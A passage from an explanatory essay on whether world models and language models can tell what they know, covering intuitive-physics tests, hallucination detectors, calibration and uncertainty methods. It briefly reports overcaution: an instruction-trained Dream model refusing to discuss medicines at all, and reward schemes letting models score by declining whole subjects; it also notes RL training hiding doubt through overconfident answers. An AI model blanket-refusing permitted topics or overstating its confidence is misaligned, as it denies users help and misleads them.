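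A later test, *IntPhys 2* (2025), shows how limited this ability was. It uses more varied and complex scenes to check whether models expect objects to persist, keep their properties, move continuously and not pass through one another. People were almost always right, but most of the models tested performed at chance.

LeCun's comparison between children and language models is relevant to how much video a system needs. He estimates that a child's eyes take in as many bytes before the age of four as all public text contains. By that measure, children learn from a large amount of data. But much of that video is redundant, and the estimate doesn't show that a child needs all of it. Children born blind get none of this visual data, yet they learn to speak and reason about objects.

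Measured in hours, however, a child who sees for ten hours a day gets about 14,600 hours of visual input by age four, while V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of video, roughly 70 times as much. It still can't do most of what a four-year-old can. But Garrido and colleagues found that models trained on one week of unique video already scored above chance on intuitive physics. Some basic expectations about objects may need little data, while most of what a child learns depends on something else, such as acting on the world and talking to people.

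The gap is largest for language. Researchers commonly estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, and LLaDA trained on about 23,000 times as many tokens. Children learn language differently from current models, and vision may be part of the reason. But LeCun's figures aren't evidence for a JEPA over other designs that can learn from video, such as a model that predicts pixels. That evidence would have to come from experiments like Garrido and colleagues'.

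They also don't show that learning from video makes a system more truthful. A model can predict that a ball will reappear from behind a screen without having learned when someone was born. VL-JEPA, which builds on V-JEPA 2, learned to caption videos from fewer examples than a similar system that predicted tokens. But it was no better than some small language models at determining whether an object was in a picture.

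## Can these systems tell what they do not know?

A model that has never seen Adam Kalai's birthday can still avoid giving a false date by declining to answer. This requires an internal difference between a date the model has learned and one it is guessing, and that difference has to affect what it writes.

### Signals in an ordinary language model

An autoregressive model computes a probability distribution for every token, and the entropy of that distribution is a possible sign of doubt. If the model has learned nothing about a person's birthday, it should spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, which gives an entropy of ln 365, or about 5.9. If it gives one date a probability of 99%, the entropy is only about 0.1. The entropy makes the two cases easy to tell apart, even though the model writes a single date in both.

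Token probabilities also depend on wording. A model may put all its probability on answers that mean Paris and still divide it between "Paris", "in Paris" and "the French capital". Researchers can get around this by sampling several answers and comparing their meanings. For example, DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai were a sign of guessing that was visible without access to the model's probabilities. But sampling takes extra computation, and the samples will agree if the model has learned a common misconception.

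Two other signals are the confidence a model states in words and the patterns in its internal activations, which a small classifier can learn to recognize. In *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-8B's activations for the same answers with and without its written reasoning, and found that the reasoning sometimes made false answers harder to detect. Reasoning can vary a great deal without changing the answer, and a classifier may learn that variation instead of the patterns that distinguish true answers from false ones.

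They therefore test how easily the answer changes. When the reasoning ends, they add a little random noise to the model's internal state and have it answer again, expecting a guess to change more readily than a fact the model has learned. They then train a small network to place activations close together if the answers agree and far apart if they don't. This requires no human labels and leaves the language model unchanged. It raised their detection score on TruthfulQA to 86.64%, better than any method they compared it with. A misconception that the model has learned thoroughly could still go undetected, because a little noise wouldn't change the answer.

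### Calibration before and after post-training

A signal can separate facts from guesses and still give the wrong probabilities. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) found that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The models could also estimate the probability that one of their own answers was true, and did so better after seeing several of their other attempts. Models trained to predict whether they could answer a question could partly do so for new kinds of question, but their probabilities there were poorly calibrated.

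Expected calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a model assigns to its answers and how often those answers are right. In OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, this error rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after reinforcement learning.

Rewarding only correct answers can have this effect. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and A is right with a probability of 60%. Cross-entropy training does best by giving A exactly 60%. In reinforcement learning with one point for a correct answer, a model that chooses A with probability q expects

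0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

points. It gains by raising q to 100%, which hides the doubt. The information may survive in a distorted form, however. Kadavath and colleagues found that a single adjustment of temperature largely restored calibration in a model trained on human feedback.

### What a discriminator's score means

A GAN's generator gives no probability for its output, and the discriminator's rating can't replace one because it compares how common a sample is in the data with how common it is in the generator's output. If the generator writes a true sentence nine times as often as it appears in the data, an optimal discriminator rates that sentence 0.1. Once the generator matches the data, any errors it has copied are rated 0.5, the same as everything else.

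Another option is to run the generator several times with different random numbers and treat varied answers as a sign of uncertainty. Mode collapse makes this unreliable, because a collapsed generator can give the same answer every time even when it hasn't learned the fact.

### Prediction error in a JEPA

A system can't compute a JEPA's energy, its prediction error, until the target is available. Before then, it has only a single predicted point. Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, shows that minimising squared error is equivalent to fitting a bell curve around that point. For a prediction ẑ and a target z, the negative log-probability is

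‖z − ẑ‖² / (2σ²) + constant,

where σ is the width of the curve. An ordinary JEPA keeps σ the same for every input, so its prediction for a coin toss implies as much certainty as its prediction for a ball rolling across a table.

After the event, prediction error can be a strong signal. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) reports errors 10 to 1,000 times the normal level when researchers replaced the true next state with one from another clip. But harmless changes can also raise the error. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) reports that, in the two-room task, LeWorldModel's error was only 1.3 times as large when an object teleported as when it changed colour. The ratio was 7.5 for the paper's own system, Fork-JEPA, which learns to compare the results of different actions from the same starting state.

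To serve as a warning, the error also needs a threshold that works across different scenes. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested V-JEPA 2 on computer-generated videos of a ball falling toward a solid platform or a gap. The ball then either stopped at the height of the platform, which is impossible over the gap, or kept falling, which is impossible over the platform.

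The average error was higher in both settings when the ball stopped, so a ball that passed through the solid platform produced less error than one that landed normally. Hristov and colleagues set a single threshold using separate scenes, and it classified 53.9% of the clips correctly, where guessing would get 50%. It flagged about 69% of the possible events as impossible, including every normal landing. V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys came from comparing matched pairs of videos, which doesn't require a threshold. But even between matched videos of the platform, the impossible one had the lower error on average.

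### Adding uncertainty to a JEPA

Huang's VJEPA, a different system from the V-JEPA video models, predicts the width of the bell curve as well as its centre. In one dimension, the prediction part of the loss is

(z − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ,

leaving out a constant, where μ is the predicted centre. If the model is typically off by 2, the average loss is 2.0 for a width of 1, 1.19 for a width of 2 and 1.51 for a width of 4. Training therefore favours a width that matches the typical error. Huang tested the system on a small artificial problem, where it learned to ignore a noisy distraction. That is evidence of useful embeddings, but it doesn't establish that the predicted widths are right on real data.

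A single wide curve would still be centred between Paris and Lyon. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) combines several curves, so each possible outcome can have its own centre and probability. It also separates the uncertainty within each outcome from the uncertainty about which outcome will occur.

*EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to change what a system does. Its example is a robot looking for a fridge that it can't yet see. An ordinary JEPA may predict that the fridge is where it stood in the training data, even if it is on the other side of this kitchen. EpicWorldModel instead samples several possible futures and measures how much they vary. Its planner favours actions that bring the robot closer to its goal, with a bonus for those with uncertain results, so the robot goes and looks. Across tasks with hidden goals, its success rate was up to 22% better than LeWorldModel's.

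This is close to LeCun's suggestion that a system should gather information when its predictions are unreliable. But the samples vary only if the model has learned that different outcomes are possible. If every training kitchen had its fridge on the right, the samples could all put the fridge there and be wrong.

Another approach is to train several predictors separately and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested three predictors built like DINO-WM on the task of pushing a T-shaped block. For predictions one step ahead in familiar conditions, disagreement was a fair guide to which had the largest errors, with a rank correlation of 0.56. By 15 steps ahead, the correlation had fallen to 0.22.

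They then changed the conditions partway through a run. When the floor became slippery, errors in the block's predicted position rose to 2.8 times their normal size, but disagreement fell by 23%. A change in lighting, which did not affect the block's movement, raised disagreement by 13%.

The predictors missed the slippery floor because they made almost no use of how the block had been moving. When the researchers replaced the earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all movement, the predictions hardly got worse. Friction had never varied in the training data, so training did little to make the predictors use the block's movement. Adding more predictors with the same weakness wouldn't help. The error between predicted and observed embeddings roughly doubled on the slippery floor, but it could be measured only after each step had happened.

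Khan and Šiljak trained their predictors for only about 5% as many steps as the original DINO-WM, so the figures might change with more training. However, the original model also ignored the block's movement. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a related limit with five predictors. Their disagreement ranked their errors well near the training data, with a correlation of 0.678, but the correlation fell to 0.027 further away.

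A trained encoder may also contain a measure of how familiar an input is. Training against collapse spreads embeddings out evenly, so the encoder has to stretch each region in proportion to how crowded it is with training examples. In *Gaussian Embeddings*, Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025) use this to define JEPA-SCORE, which adds up the logarithms of the stretching factors around an input. A low score indicates an unfamiliar input.

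On artificial data, the score's correlation with the true density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94. Most of the large pretrained encoders tested gave galaxies lower scores than everyday photographs. The score is a promising way to detect unusual pictures before making a prediction, since a galaxy looks very different from a street. It may not help much with missing facts, because a question about a stranger's birthday looks much like one about Einstein's.

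### Energy-based transformers

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, apply energy directly to language. An ordinary transformer computes its next-token probabilities in a single run of the network. An energy-based transformer starts with a random prediction, ŷ, and computes how well it fits the text so far, x. It then adjusts the prediction to lower the energy,

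ŷ ← ŷ − α∇E(x, ŷ),

and repeats, with α setting the size of each step. Training compares the final prediction with the actual next token, using the usual cross-entropy loss, and adjusts the network so that these steps lead to a better prediction.

The model can take more steps for a difficult token, or make several attempts and keep the one with the lowest energy. This addresses LeCun's objection to fixed computation per token, although the language version still generates text from left to right.

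As Gladstone and colleagues increased the amount of data, the number of layers and other resources, their model improved up to 35% faster than a standard transformer. Extra computation improved their model's predictions on unfamiliar text by as much as 29%. The standard transformer had no comparable way to refine its prediction of a single token. Larger language models can use extra computation by writing out their reasoning, but the models in this experiment were too small to benefit.

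Such small models got few answers right, so the researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. On school mathematics, the energy-based model did better than the standard one, with a perplexity of 43.3 against 49.6. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, it was slightly worse, at 53.1 against 52.3. The researchers expect larger models to benefit more, but that is a long extrapolation, since Llama 3 trained on about 1,000 times as much data as these models.

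The energy reflected how hard a token was to predict. It was low for words such as "the" and "but", and stayed higher for "fox" and "problem". But a word that is hard to predict isn't necessarily false. The language experiments measured how well the model predicted text, so they don't show whether high energy indicates a false statement.

### The record of a diffusion model's passes

A diffusion language model gives probabilities for every hidden position on every pass, so it leaves a longer record than an autoregressive model. Chang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *TraceDet*, looked for signs of hallucination in this record. When they asked who played the main role in the comedy *Life's Too Short*, one model's draft named Hugh Mack, then "Tom F", and finally Tom Hardy, although the right answer is Warwick Davis. Other drafts alternated between right and wrong answers. But when asked for the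 US capital between 1785 and 1790, the model had written Philadelphia by step 8 and kept it to the end. The right answer is New York.

TraceDet records the entropy at each position on each pass. One part of the detector learns which passes are most informative, and another uses them to estimate the probability that the answer is false. The researchers tested it on three sets of questions and measured its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen false answer higher than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

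| Detector | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy over all passes | 62.8% | 65.3% |
| EigenScore (compares several sampled answers) | 63.2% | 69.8% |
| TraceDet without selecting passes | 69.1% | 78.4% |
| TraceDet | 72.0% | 80.8% |

TraceDet also took about a fifth as long as EigenScore, the best existing method, because it needs only one answer. Most of its advantage over average entropy came from learning how uncertainty changes between passes. Selecting passes added two or three points, which may be due to chance because each set had only 200 test questions.

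Later detectors use the same record in other ways. *DynHD* (2026) learns how uncertainty normally develops for a given question and looks for departures from that pattern. *TRE* (2026) uses the entropy of newly revealed tokens, especially late ones, and matches or beats TraceDet without training.

These results show that the passes contain useful information, but they don't show that diffusion models have a better signal than autoregressive ones. Chang and colleagues compared detectors on the same diffusion models and didn't compare those models with autoregressive counterparts. It would also be hard for any of these methods to detect a wrong answer that the model gives with high confidence from the first pass to the last.

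### From a signal to an answer

TraceDet doesn't change what the diffusion model writes, so the model still answers "Tom Hardy" and a separate program has to flag the answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. An AUROC of about 81% is consistent with a detector that flags 65% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. Withholding every flagged answer would reduce the wrong answers from 40 to 14 but would also remove 12 of the 60 right ones.

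Developers can instead train the model to express its doubt. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues had a language model state a confidence, q, with each answer. Its reward was

R = C − (q − C)²,

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns 0.20. The model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right, so it doesn't benefit from giving a bad answer with honest low confidence. On HotpotQA, the expected calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 with this reward, with almost no loss of accuracy.

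*TruthRL* (2025) trains models more directly to decide when to abstain, using the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose for a confidence threshold of 50%. Models trained this way hallucinated over a quarter less than those trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers.

Both rewards depend only on what the model writes, so developers could also use them to train a diffusion model or a JEPA with a decoder. But the rewards can teach a model to decline the right questions only if the part that writes the answer receives some signal that distinguishes known facts from guesses. In an autoregressive model, the activations that produce a date can also produce "I don't know". A decoder that receives only a JEPA's point prediction may get the same kind of embedding for a guess as for a known fact. A model that can't tell the two apart can still improve its score by declining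 a whole subject, much as the instruction-trained version of Dream often refused to discuss medicines at all.
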